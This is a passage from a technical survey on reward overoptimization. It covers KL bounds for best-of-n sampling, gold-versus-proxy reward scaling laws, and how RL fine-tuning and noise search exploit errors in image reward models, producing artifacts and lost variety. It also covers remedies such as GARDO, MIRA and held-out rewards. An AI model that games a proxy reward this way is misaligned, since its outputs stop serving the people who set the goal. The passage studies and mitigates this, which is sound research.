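The result does not depend on the model, the prompt or the reward. The next table also gives the chance that the selected image outscores one random base image, n/(n + 1). The last two columns assume that rewards follow a normal distribution. Tilting such a distribution raises the mean by √(2·KL) standard deviations, the most any method can achieve with that divergence.

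| n | KL (nats) | Win rate against one base image | Reward gain of best-of-n (standard deviations) | Gain of the tilted target at the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% | 2.34 | 2.52 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% | 3.24 | 3.44 |

Going from 16 images to 1,000 takes over 60 times the compute but only about triples the KL divergence.

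Best-of-n can also make any one kind of image at most n times as common as it is in the base model, because the density n·F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ never exceeds n. If one base image in a million has a strange pattern that the picker wrongly scores highly, best-of-16 returns such an image at most 16 times in a million.

### When the formula is only an upper bound

The derivation assumes that no two candidates tie. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, point out that many papers treated the formula as exact in all cases, and prove that it is an upper bound. In their simplest example, a model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and the reward prefers 1. As n grows, best-of-n outputs 1 almost every time, and its KL divergence from the base model approaches log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, while the value given by the formula grows without limit.

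Image generators practically never draw the same picture twice, but a pass/fail reward such as GenEval gives many different pictures the same score. Suppose the base model passes with probability s and the picker breaks ties at random. Best-of-n then passes with probability q = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, and the passing images keep their relative frequencies, so

KL = q log(q/s) + (1 − q) log[(1 − q)/(1 − s)].

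For best-of-16, the KL divergence is 0.91 nats if s = 0.4. If s = 0.01, it is 0.27 nats, because usually none of the 16 images passes and the picker chooses at random. The general formula gives 1.84 nats in both cases.

Beirami and colleagues also analyse drawing images until one reaches a fixed score. If a fraction w of base images reach it, this takes 1/w draws on average, moves log(1/w) nats from the base model, and produces an image that beats a random base image with probability 1 − w/2. With an average of four draws, it wins 87.5% of the time at 1.39 nats, while best-of-4 wins 80% at 0.64 nats. Best-of-10 wins 91% at 1.40 nats. Drawing until success therefore wins more often for the same average number of draws, but best-of-n wins more often at the same KL.

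### RL and gradient search have no built-in limit

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), a language model's KL divergence from the base model grew roughly with the square of the number of RL steps when there was no penalty. Each update starts from the previous model, so the changes accumulate. Only a KL penalty or early stopping limits how far the model moves.

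Gradient search over the noise has no formula for its KL from the base model either. Fifty rounds of ReNO generate 50 images, but these are not independent draws, so the n-fold limit doesn't apply. The search can reach an image that would not turn up in a million random draws. ReNO's penalty keeps the length of the noise vector typical, but a vector of typical length can still produce a very unusual image.

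### The gold reward model experiment

Gao and colleagues studied how far a language model can be optimized against a reward model before quality falls. Having people judge every optimized response would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and used 90,000 of those pairs to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, by best-of-n or by RL, and scored the results with the gold model.

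The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d = √KL, these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- RL: d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial gain and β how fast the proxy's errors erode it. Both values vary by method and proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The RL curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls more slowly. A larger proxy had a smaller β, so optimization could go further before the gold score fell. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

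The best-of-n curve, whose form Gao and colleagues chose using data up to n = 1,000, also predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or 10 nats. Image searches rarely go that far. Best-of-16 has d = 1.35, and best-of-1,000 has d = 2.43.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the RL curve also fits DPO and similar methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score. Methods that do without a reward model can therefore still overoptimize. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose a different law that accounts for the amount of preference data used to train the proxy. Using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, they report that the law explains 97 to 99% of the variance for both best-of-n and tilting.

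### Why RL uses more KL for the same gain

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, RL needed far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold score. Splitting the divergence into two parts shows why. One part measures the change in the distribution of rewards, and the other measures changes among outputs with the same reward. For best-of-n the second part is zero, because the density ratio depends only on the reward. RL also changes wording, length and other features that don't affect the reward, which adds to the KL.

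When gold score is plotted against proxy score instead of KL, the curves for RL and best-of-n are much more alike, and RL reaches a higher peak gold score. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare how strongly different methods optimize.

They also found that a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL but not the gold score, so it helped no more than early stopping. They warn that this may depend on the training settings. In Flow-GRPO's image experiments, by contrast, the penalty preserved image quality at the same GenEval score. This is possibly because GenEval does not measure image quality, so the penalty preserved something missing from the reward, whereas the proxy and gold models in the language experiment measured the same thing.

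### Best-of-64 against RL in WebGPT

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) used human judges for an early comparison of RL and best-of-64 sampling. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate human demonstrations of answering questions by searching the web, and then applied either RL or best-of-64 with the same reward model. Compared with the imitation model's answers, people preferred the best-of-64 answers 68% of the time and the RL answers 58% of the time.

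Best-of-64 used 64 times the compute per answer and could visit many more websites before choosing. Nakano and colleagues also suggest that the reward model was more robust to best-of-n than to RL, because it was trained mainly on data from the imitation model and from best-of-n. Applying best-of-64 to the RL model gave little benefit over best-of-64 alone. They think this may be because RL had made the answers less varied and both methods exploited the same reward model.

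If people had ranked the samples exactly as the reward model did, best-of-64 would have won 98.5% of the time. It won 68% of the time because the reward model makes errors and people disagree with each other.

This result favours search, as do the comparisons with DPO models, which also learned from general preferences. In Bhatnagar's study, a single image from the RL-tuned model beat best-of-16, but the training reward was much closer to the test.

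### Nearly optimal, if the picker is right

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, derive the distribution with the highest win rate against the base model at a given KL. It is proportional to p(x)·exp(c·F(x)), where p is the base model and F(x) is the image's rank by reward among the base model's samples. At the same KL, best-of-n's win rate is within one percentage point of this optimum for every n. The gap is largest at n = 2, where best-of-n wins 66.7% of the time and the optimum is about 67.6%.

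The win rate here uses the same reward that selects the output, so the theorem assumes perfect selection. Gui and colleagues also found that estimated KL can fail to reflect obvious changes, such as large differences in answer length between fine-tuned language models.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study what happens when the picker makes errors. Let ε² be its mean squared error on the base model's outputs. Best-of-N makes any output at most N times as likely, so the mean squared error on the selected outputs is at most Nε², and the typical error at most √N·ε. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants, this gives the following bound on how far best-of-N falls short of a better distribution π*:

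C·log(1/ε)/N + √N·ε.

C measures how well the base model covers π*. If π* is the base model restricted to its correct images, and these make up 1% of its output, C is 100. As N grows, the first term falls because the candidates are more likely to include a good one, and the second rises because they are also more likely to include one that the picker scores too highly. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the loss does grow like √N·ε, as the bound allows.

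They propose drawing a candidate at random instead of choosing the top one. Each candidate is weighted by how far its score exceeds a threshold, and those below the threshold get zero weight. Because the weight rises linearly with the score rather than exponentially, one extreme score has less influence, and they prove that the guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell, while their method's accuracy did not show this decline. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall on GSM8K and avoids it with a different method, which discounts uncertain scores.

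### Finding the best number of samples

A small example shows why average quality can rise and then fall as n grows. Suppose an image's true quality equals its rank on the picker's scale, from 0 to 1, except that the top 1% are scored too high and have a true quality of 0. The average quality of best-of-n is then n/(n + 1)·0.99ⁿ⁺¹, which is 0.49 for one image, 0.81 for ten, 0.51 for 64 and almost zero for 1,000.

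Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that as n increases, true quality either rises throughout, falls throughout, or changes direction exactly once. Their algorithm HedgeTune uses this result to find the best n from a sample of outputs with both picker scores and true rewards.

The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose the correct images are those the picker ranks between the 50th and 80th percentiles, plus its top 0.1%. Best-of-n is then correct 30% of the time for n = 1, 39% for n = 2, 3% for n = 20 and 63% for n = 1,000, so accuracy rises, falls and then rises again. The conclusion holds if true quality changes direction at most once as the picker's score rises. If it changes direction more often, a developer should test a wide range of n.

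Khalaf and colleagues also consider setting the number of candidates to one plus a Poisson random variable. If rewards are uniformly distributed, this comes within 0.007 nats of the tilted distribution with the same mean reward. Another option, here called soft best-of-n, is to sample one of the candidates with probability proportional to exp(λr). *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests this with 75 candidates on models that control robots and describes the benefit as modest.

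### What RL does to pass@k

Research on language models often reports pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, which equals the accuracy of best-of-k with a perfect picker. According to Bhatnagar's summary of recent findings, RL on rewards that a program can check raises pass@1 but often not pass@k for large k, and RL models rarely solve problems that the base model fails on every attempt. Some work finds that models trained for longer can solve new problems.

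The average can hide large differences between prompts. Suppose the base model succeeds on one prompt with probability 0.5 and on another with probability 0.02, and RL changes these to 0.9 and 0.001. Average pass@1 rises from 0.26 to 0.45, but pass@128 falls from 0.96 to 0.56.

An exact tilt by a pass/fail reward never lowers the odds of success on any prompt, so it could not cause such a fall. When a base model overtakes its RL version at large k, as Wang and Ying observed with images, training must have moved away from the tilted target on at least some prompts.

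*What should post-training optimize?* (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026) proposes a way to train language models for the best of many outputs without sampling that many during training. QUPO has the same aim, but its groups must be at least as large as the largest k it trains for. The new method draws a small group, measures the mean and spread of its highest rewards, and extrapolates to a much larger N by assuming that the upper tail is Gaussian. It achieved better best-of-N results than GRPO in instruction-following tests. A pass/fail image reward has no Gaussian tail, so the method would need changes to work with GenEval.

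### What carries over to images

The best-of-n results apply directly to image generators, because they require only independent samples and a score. Beirami and colleagues cite an extension of the KL bound to continuous outputs, such as those of diffusion models. The tilted target is also the same for text and images. Huang and colleagues' method requires only samples from the generator, so it could run on a hosted image service.

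Gao and colleagues fitted α and β to particular language models and preference scores, so their curves are harder to transfer to image generators. An object detector or an image preference model makes different errors, and a developer would have to measure the curves again for each image reward.

Pixels, unlike words, vary continuously, so an optimizer for an image generator can follow the reward's gradient to small changes that raise the score without improving the picture. The language-model experiments did not include this kind of optimization. Gao and colleagues note that very small, well-targeted changes can greatly alter a model's behaviour within a small KL budget. The fitted curves are therefore a poor guide to when ReFL, reward-gradient guidance or ReNO will start to damage images.

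KL also measures different quantities in language models and image generators. A language model can compute the probability of a finished answer, whereas Flow-GRPO has to add up the divergences of the denoising steps. This total, the path KL, is at least as large as the divergence between the finished images, and it depends on how much noise the sampler adds. With Flow-GRPO's step formula, the divergence of one step is proportional to (1 + a²/2)²/a², where a sets the noise level. Lowering a from 0.7 to 0.1 multiplies that divergence by 32 for the same weights and the same noisy images. Yet a deterministic sampler running those weights produces the same pictures whichever a was used to measure the KL. A reported path KL is therefore not directly comparable to the 1.84 nats of best-of-16.

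Accuracy gives a lower limit on the divergence between finished images. By the pass/fail formula above, the rise from 26.6% to 92.4% on Bhatnagar's position prompts requires an average divergence of at least 0.98 nats. The actual divergence may be much larger, since RL can also change style, colour and composition in ways that a correctness check does not measure.

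## Detecting and limiting reward overoptimization in images

Different image rewards fail in different ways, and the damage is often visible. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained one generator for about 3,000 RL steps with each of four rewards: HPS, an object detector, a vision-language model that checks the prompt, and HPS plus the detector. The generator, Janus-Pro, produces an image token by token, as a language model produces text, so the results may not carry over exactly to diffusion models.

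Training on HPS produced vivid, oversaturated pictures that followed their prompts less closely, and the scores began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. Training on the detector and on the vision-language model produced plain scenes built around the requested objects, with lower preference and quality scores. All four runs also produced structural errors, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

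Most rewards barely detect such errors. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one sound image and one containing an artifact. HPS scored the sound image higher in 53% of pairs, and a widely used aesthetic score in only 42%. ImageReward reached 68%, the best of the existing rewards, with ties counted as half. The detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, so training a model on that score would often not penalize artifacts such as a broken racket.

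The errors did not always make the images worse overall. When GPT-4o rated realism on WISE, a separate benchmark, all four runs of the 1-billion-parameter model scored above the base model. With 7 billion parameters, training on HPS lowered the realism rating from 0.547 to 0.475 but raised the aesthetic rating from 0.553 to 0.653. The detector run also lowered realism, to 0.517.

Training an image generator to render text accurately can degrade the rest of the image if the reward only checks the text. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the reward 1 − (character errors)/(characters requested), with a minimum of zero. A sign that should read OPEN but reads OPFN scores 0.75, regardless of how the rest of the image looks. Without a KL penalty, the model learned to write the words, but its images became noisy and their backgrounds blurred.

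The table shows this run and others on the GenEval reward. Training did not use HPSv3 or CLIPScore. GARDO is the remedy He and colleagues propose.

| Training run | Steps | Trained reward | HPSv3 | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 0.58 text, 0.63 GenEval | 9.70 | 28.2 |
| Text, Flow-GRPO without KL | 600 | 0.93 | 8.11 | 27.9 |
| Text, Flow-GRPO with KL | 600 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 28.6 |
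| Text, GARDO | 600 | 0.92 | 9.75 | 28.7 |
| GenEval, Flow-GRPO without KL | 2,000 | 0.95 | 6.73 | 28.4 |
| GenEval, Flow-GRPO with KL | 2,000 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 28.7 |
| GenEval, GARDO | 2,000 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 29.4 |
| GenEval, DiffusionNFT without KL | 400 | 0.94 | 5.66 | 28.8 |
| GenEval, DiffusionNFT with KL | 400 | 0.72 | 11.51 | 29.1 |
| GenEval, DiffusionNFT with KL | 1,200 | 0.90 | 10.04 | 29.0 |
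| GenEval, DiffusionNFT with GARDO | 400 | 0.95 | 12.17 | 29.2 |

In the GenEval runs without a penalty, HPSv3 fell sharply but CLIPScore rose slightly. CLIPScore and GenEval both measure how well an image matches the prompt, so a developer who watched only CLIPScore would have missed the damage.

### Search overoptimizes too

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, used five rewards to select the best of 16, 64 and 256 images from Stable Diffusion 2.1. When they selected with BLIP-2, a vision-language model not trained on human preferences, the images got worse as the number of candidates grew. The other rewards generally did better, though CLIP sometimes selected less realistic images when there were many candidates, and ImageReward sometimes selected images with objects only partly in view.

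The main evidence for this decline is a set of sample images rather than a measured curve. But the researchers also collected human labels for 27,500 images, which show how weak BLIP-2 is at selecting images. On prompts that specify a count, BLIP-2 scored a correct image above an incorrect one 57% of the time, compared with 73% for PickScore.

Noise search can overoptimize the reward much more severely. Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *MIRA*, ran direct noise optimization (DNO) on Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 50 rounds with 45 animal prompts. The average aesthetic score rose from 5.37 to 9.04, while best-of-50 reached only about 6.1. But GPT-4o chose the DNO image over an ordinary one for just 42% of prompts. The high-scoring image for one prompt, which was meant to show a fly, did not contain one. When the reward was darkness, DNO turned an image meant to show a white cat almost completely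 black.

### Why gradients make it worse

Best-of-n can only choose among images that the base model drew, but a gradient shows how to change an image to raise its score. If the score depends smoothly on d numbers, a small step along the gradient changes it about √d times as much as a step of the same length in a typical random direction. The starting noise of Stable Diffusion 1.5 consists of 16,384 numbers, so the factor is about 128. The gradient combines thousands of tiny changes, including those that exploit errors in the reward model.

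*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) addresses reward overoptimization by taking gradients from a version of the reward model that is less sensitive to small changes in its input and weights.

A noise search can drift to noise unlike any used to train the generator. Penalties on the noise limit this drift, but DNO reached its score of 9.04 with such a penalty in place.

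Noise that still looks Gaussian can also lead to an image the model would rarely generate. Zhai and colleagues illustrate this with a one-dimensional sampler that multiplies its state by θ at each step and adds noise of standard deviation σ. If θ is above 1 and the sampler runs for many steps, two starting points a distance δ apart give output distributions with a KL divergence of about (θ² − 1)δ²/(2σ²). With σ = 1 and δ = 0.1, the divergence is about 0.015 nats for θ = 2 and 0.5 nats for θ = 10. Real generators are more complicated, but the example shows that no fixed limit on changes to the noise guarantees a similar image.

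### KL penalties and GARDO

In the table, an ordinary KL penalty kept HPSv3 above the base model's score in every run, but it slowed learning. On GenEval, Flow-GRPO reached 0.81 with the penalty and 0.95 without it in the same number of steps. The penalized Flow-GRPO runs also skipped dividing by the group's standard deviation, but skipping this step made little difference by itself. The division can exaggerate trivial differences, since rewards of 0.900, 0.901, 0.902 and 0.903 get the same advantages as 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9.

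*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) argues that the penalty mainly delays overoptimization, because runs with and without it looked similarly damaged once they reached comparable rewards. The DiffusionNFT runs only partly support this. The penalized run took three times as many steps to reach a reward of 0.90, but its HPSv3 score was 10.04, compared with 5.66 for the unpenalized run at 0.94. Aesthetic scores fell below the base model's 5.07 in both runs, to 4.55 with the penalty and 4.23 without it.

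GARDO applies the penalty only to suspicious images. For each image, it computes

U = (share of the batch it beats on the trained reward) − (average share it beats on two other rewards).

The other rewards are ImageReward and an aesthetic score. An image that beats 95% of the batch on lettering but only 20% and 10% on the other two has U = 0.80. GARDO penalizes the roughly 10% of images with the highest U. It also replaces the reference model with the current one after at most 100 updates, so the penalty limits how fast the model moves away from the original base model but not how far.

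On the text reward, GARDO almost matched the unpenalized run and kept HPSv3 at the base model's level. On GenEval with Flow-GRPO, it reached 0.95 with a small loss in HPSv3. Part of the gain comes from a separate term that encourages variety; without it, HPSv3 was 8.61 instead of 9.27. GARDO adds two lightweight reward models to training. The GARDO paper lists ImageReward and the aesthetic score among its unseen tests, but both help decide which images to penalize, so HPSv3, PickScore and CLIPScore are fairer evidence.

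### Stopping early and improving the reward

Early stopping takes almost no extra computation beyond testing checkpoints, but it gives up any real improvement later training would have brought. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) adds that early stopping ends training before collapse without removing the cause. The stopping rule also matters. Kim, Jeong and colleagues chose the earliest checkpoint at which the largest number of images outscored the base model's on the training reward, so their rule could not detect images that this reward overrates.

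The same researchers tried to make the reward more reliable with a method called TextNorm. It scores the image against the real prompt and against similar but wrong prompts, such as "three dogs" when the user asked for two. The new reward is the real prompt's share of the total,

exp(r₀/τ) / [exp(r₀/τ) + Σ exp(rⱼ/τ)],

where r₀ is the score for the real prompt, the rⱼ are the scores for the wrong ones and τ is a constant. A picture that suits both prompts equally well gets little credit. TextNorm then averages this reward over ImageReward and PickScore and, for some prompts, subtracts a penalty when the two disagree.

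PickScore alone had a 76% chance of scoring a correct image above an incorrect one. Using the wrong prompts raised this to 78%, and adding ImageReward with the disagreement penalty raised it to 82%. After supervised fine-tuning, people judged images from the model trained with TextNorm better matched to the prompt about twice as often as images from models trained on either reward alone. With RL, TextNorm improved prompt-matching even more but lowered image quality. Kim, Jeong and colleagues suspect this is because the labels used to tune TextNorm mainly measured prompt-matching. The method also needs several reward calls per image, and often a language model to write the wrong prompts.

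Averaging rewards does little to fix errors that none of them penalizes. Hong and colleagues found that combining HPS with the detector gave steadier gains than using either alone, but the structural errors remained. They therefore added ArtifactReward, which is the probability that a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model answers "no" when asked whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. An automatic search refined the question using about 200 labelled images. They then added ArtifactReward to HPS training of the larger Janus-Pro and had GPT-4o, rather than people, rate the images. The realism rating rose from 0.475 to 0.661, and the aesthetic rating fell from 0.653 to 0.582.

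*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) also penalizes known failures. One kind of check looks for faults visible in a single image, such as garbled text that nobody requested. Another compares the image with the frozen base model's image for the same prompt, which can reveal gradual drift. Such checks catch only failures that someone has already noticed.

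### Tempered particles and image-space penalties

DAS, the particle method of Kim, Kim and Park, applies the reward gradually. As *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) sets out, its target at time t is proportional to

pₜ(xₜ) exp(λₜ r(x̂₀)),

where x̂₀ is the predicted clean image and λₜ rises from zero at pure noise to the full λ at the end. As in FK steering with gradient guidance, the particles follow the reward gradient and reweighting corrects for the move. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025) explains that the gradual increase reduces the bias from poor reward estimates at high noise.

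DAS targets a fixed distribution, so adding particles brings its samples closer to that distribution, whereas adding rounds to DNO keeps raising the score. This may be why DAS scored higher than fine-tuned models on rewards that neither had optimized. But DAS cannot correct a wrong reward. If two images are equally likely under the base model and the reward rates the worse one 0.5 higher, then at λ = 10 the exact tilted distribution produces the worse one about 150 times as often. The same applies to training with a KL penalty.

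MIRA is a modified noise search. Zhai and colleagues argue that the penalty should apply to the images and not to the noise, so they add an approximate KL term,

β(S₀ − S), with S = Σ σₜ²‖s(xₜ)‖²,

where s is the score, S₀ is the same sum for the original noise and β sets the strength. The approximation is loose. It is zero whenever the two sums are equal, even if the images differ, and it can be negative, which a KL divergence never is. The experiments are therefore better support for MIRA than the derivation.

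In a study with 100 participants, MIRA was chosen over DNO in 80% of comparisons on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 56% on SDXL, and over ReNO in 63% on SDXL-Turbo. On a separate distance measure, MIRA's images were closer to the base model's than DNO's were (0.063 versus 0.281).

MIRA raised the aesthetic score only from 5.37 to 5.65. It took five minutes per image, whereas best-of-50 took 1.6 minutes and scored higher. The main comparisons ran DNO for all 50 rounds, so they don't show whether MIRA is better than stopping DNO sooner. When the two methods being compared had equal time, GPT-4o chose MIRA over best-of-50 for 53% of prompts and over DAS for 38% with the aesthetic reward. MIRA clearly beat DAS when the reward was brightness or darkness, but GPT-4o was instructed to avoid extreme colours and images that were all black or white, which favours methods that change the picture less.

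### A procedure for finding the turning point

A developer can use the same test for search and training:

1. Hold out at least one reward of a different kind. For a text-reading or detector reward, use a preference score, and for a preference score, use a detector. PickScore and HPSv2 are a poor pair, because both learn human preferences and both start from CLIP. Keep the held-out reward out of any ensemble or penalty.
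2. Choose test prompts that played no part in training and score the base model on both rewards.
3. Increase one setting at a time, such as n, λ, search rounds or training steps, and record both rewards at each value.
4. Plot the held-out reward against the optimized one. Stop where the held-out reward levels off or starts to fall by more than chance would explain.
5. Have people compare the selected images with base-model images, without saying which is which. Ask separately whether each image matches the prompt and whether it looks damaged. Check the highest-scoring images in particular, because the reward's errors collect there.

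For best-of-n, one batch of N images per prompt is enough to estimate the curve for every n up to N. If the images are sorted from lowest to highest picker score, the image in position i is the best of a random set of n with probability C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The expected held-out score at each n is the sum of the images' held-out scores weighted by these probabilities.

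GARDO's longer text-reading run illustrates step 4. Between 600 and 1,400 training steps, text accuracy rose from 0.92 to 0.96, but HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51 and the GenEval score from 0.65 to 0.60. A developer should closely inspect images from both checkpoints before accepting the extra accuracy.

If the held-out reward is used to choose the stopping point, its value there is biased slightly upward. The human check or a third reward gives a fairer final estimate.

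### Steering and training at equal reward

No study described here shows that steering generally overoptimizes less than training when both reach the same reward. Zhai and colleagues' results for the aesthetic reward on Stable Diffusion 1.5 allow a rough comparison. The last column shows how often GPT-4o chose the method's image over the base model's.

| Method | Type | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | Chosen over base |
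|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO | Training | 5.62 | 24.9 | 51% |
| MIRA | Steering | 5.65 | 26.0 | 60% |
| Diffusion-DPO | Training | 5.93 | 25.3 | 49% |
| D3PO | Training | 6.03 | 23.3 | 53% |
| Best-of-50 | Steering | 6.11 | 24.1 | 56% |
| DNO | Steering | 9.04 | 23.0 | 42% |

(Another table in the paper gives best-of-50 an aesthetic score of 6.04.)

At similar aesthetic scores, MIRA has a higher CLIPScore than DDPO, and best-of-50 has a higher CLIPScore than D3PO. But Diffusion-DPO has a higher CLIPScore than best-of-50, with only a slightly lower aesthetic score. With 45 prompts, 53% and 56% differ by a single prompt.

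DAS's higher held-out scores are stronger evidence for steering, because that comparison kept the base model and reward the same. But DAS's developers ran the comparison themselves and did not match the computation per image. For language models, Gao and colleagues found that, as the proxy reward increased, RL and best-of-n lost quality at similar rates.

How a method uses the reward probably matters more than whether it changes the weights. Best-of-n can make overrated images at most n times as likely. DNO has no such limit, and it pushed the aesthetic score further beyond what the images deserved than any of the trained models in this table did.

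## Keeping the images varied

All the rewards described so far score one image at a time, so they don't penalize a generator that draws the same excellent picture for every seed. A user who requests four images to choose from would then get the same picture four times.

"Diversity" covers three separate properties. The first is variety for a single prompt, meaning how much the images differ when only the seed changes. The second is variety across prompts, which a model loses if it gives portraits, streets and cartoons the same glossy style. The third is coverage of rare but good images, meaning the model still occasionally produces an unusual picture that deserves a high score.

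### What the usual measures miss

The simplest measure of variety is the average distance between all pairs of images generated for a prompt. LPIPS computes this distance from the internal features of a vision network. Other versions use a network such as CLIP or DreamSim to summarize each image as one vector, called an embedding, and compare the embeddings. DreamSim was tuned to match human judgements of similarity.

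The average distance between pairs of images doesn't show whether the images fall into groups. Suppose 32 images form two groups of 16, with identical images inside each group and a distance of 1 between the groups. The average distance is 0.52. A set of 32 images that are all 0.52 apart has the same average, although most users would call it far more varied.

The Vendi score separates these cases. It starts from a table of similarities between all n images, with ones on the diagonal, and divides every entry by n. The eigenvalues pᵢ of this table add up to one, and the score is

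exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

The Vendi score equals 1 if all the images are identical and n, the number of images, if they have nothing in common, so one can read it as the number of clearly different images. If similarity is one minus distance, the two groups above score 2 and the evenly spread set scores 11.1. Scores from different numbers of images are not comparable, and broken images can raise the score as much as good ones.

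Measuring coverage requires comparing the new model's images with the base model's. A common measure is recall, the share of base-model images that fall within a set radius of at least one of the new model's images. The radius around each new image is the distance to, for example, its tenth-nearest neighbour among the new model's images. Recall also falls when the new model stops producing the base model's bad images.

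For rare good images, the probability of reaching a given score is a more direct measure. *iADD* (Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) calls a prompt rare if the base model seldom reaches the chosen score on it. Estimating this probability before and after training takes many draws. A Vendi score over 32 images gives almost no information about a picture that appears once in 300. The cases in which the base model overtakes its RL version at large n are signs that the probability of reaching the score fell.

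### How far the target itself narrows the images

Even perfect sampling from the tilted distribution can reduce variety. Suppose the darkness x of the background follows a standard normal distribution in the base model, and the reward is −(x − a)²/2, which is highest at x = a. The tilted distribution then has a standard deviation of 1/√(1 + λ), which is 0.5 at λ = 3 and 0.3 at λ = 10.

A mild tilt can also add variety if the good images are rare. In the earlier example with three kinds of image, the effective number of kinds (the Vendi score if different kinds have nothing in common) rises from 1.4 in the base model to 2.5 at λ = 3. It then falls towards 1 as a stronger tilt makes nearly all the images the excellent kind.

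In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) attribute the collapse of unpenalized training to the objective, not to flaws in the reward. They prove that only one image per prompt remains, assuming that image scores higher than all others. With a pass/fail reward, all correct images score the same, so the tilt leaves their relative frequencies unchanged at any λ. Unpenalized training may still collapse onto a few of them, because nothing in its objective prevents this.

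A KL penalty discourages collapse only weakly. If a model drops half of a set of equally likely images, its divergence from the base model rises by log 2, or 0.69 nats. If it keeps only one image in a hundred, the divergence rises by 4.6 nats. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out a further weakness in online RL, which computes the penalty on images that the current model generates. Once the model stops generating some kind of image, the gradient has no signal to bring that kind back.

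### What search does to variety

Best-of-n with fresh seeds keeps the images from separate requests independent of each other. The images can still look alike if the picker strongly favors one kind of image. If 10% of the base model's images contain a sunset and the picker always selects a sunset when one is available, best-of-16 returns one 81% of the time.

FK steering can make the images within a request resemble each other, because resampling replaces some particles with copies of others. Even if four particles always have equal scores, resampling them five times gives any two of the final images a 0.76 probability of descending from the same starting noise. Unequal scores raise this probability. Because sampling fixes the layout early, copies made late differ only in details.

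The max potential strengthens the effect. At λ = 10, a particle whose score stays 0.3 above another's gets 20 times the other's weight. The difference potential applies this advantage once, while the max potential applies it again at every checkpoint before the last. This probably explains why Singhal and colleagues found the particles more alike with the max potential. A user who wants four different pictures can run FK steering four times and keep one image from each run, which takes four times the computation.

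### Measured losses after RL

In the Flow-GRPO experiments, Liu and colleagues saw variety collapse when they trained on PickScore without a KL penalty. Different seeds gave nearly identical images, and the outputs converged to a single style. The average scores gave no warning:

| Model | PickScore | ImageReward | Image quality (DeQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 21.72 | 0.87 | 4.07 |
| Flow-GRPO without KL | 23.41 | 1.24 | 4.16 |
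| Flow-GRPO with KL | 23.31 | 1.28 | 4.22 |

The images from the run with the penalty stayed varied, and the reward was almost the same. The evidence for both statements is sample images, since the paper gives no diversity score.

Bhatnagar measured the loss of variety in Flow-GRPO's GenEval checkpoint, which was trained with a KL penalty. He computed the Vendi score of 32 images per prompt, using features from the vision network DINOv2. The RL model scored 3.1, meaning its images were about as varied as 3.1 clearly different ones. The base model scored 4.3 at guidance 7 and 4.9 at guidance 4.5, the setting from which RL started. Raising the guidance from 4.5 to 7 therefore removed about a third as much variety as RL did.

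Some of this loss is harmless, because the base model draws more wrong images, which add to its count of different images. But correct images also became more alike. On 202 prompts for which both models had at least eight correct images, a set of eight counted as 2.19 different images for the RL model and 2.61 for the base model. An exact tilt by a pass/fail reward would not have caused this. The training reward also gave partial credit, and it may have favoured scenes in which objects are easy to detect. For instance, objects covered 17% of the image in the RL model's pictures, compared with 30% in the base model's.

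### Comparing methods at equal reward

A model that has barely trained keeps nearly all its variety and gains almost no reward, so a diversity score means little without the reward that goes with it. A fair comparison varies the strength of each method, plots variety against reward, and reads off the variety at a reward that both methods reach. Here are some invented results:

| Method | Held-out reward | Average distance between images |
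|---|---|---|
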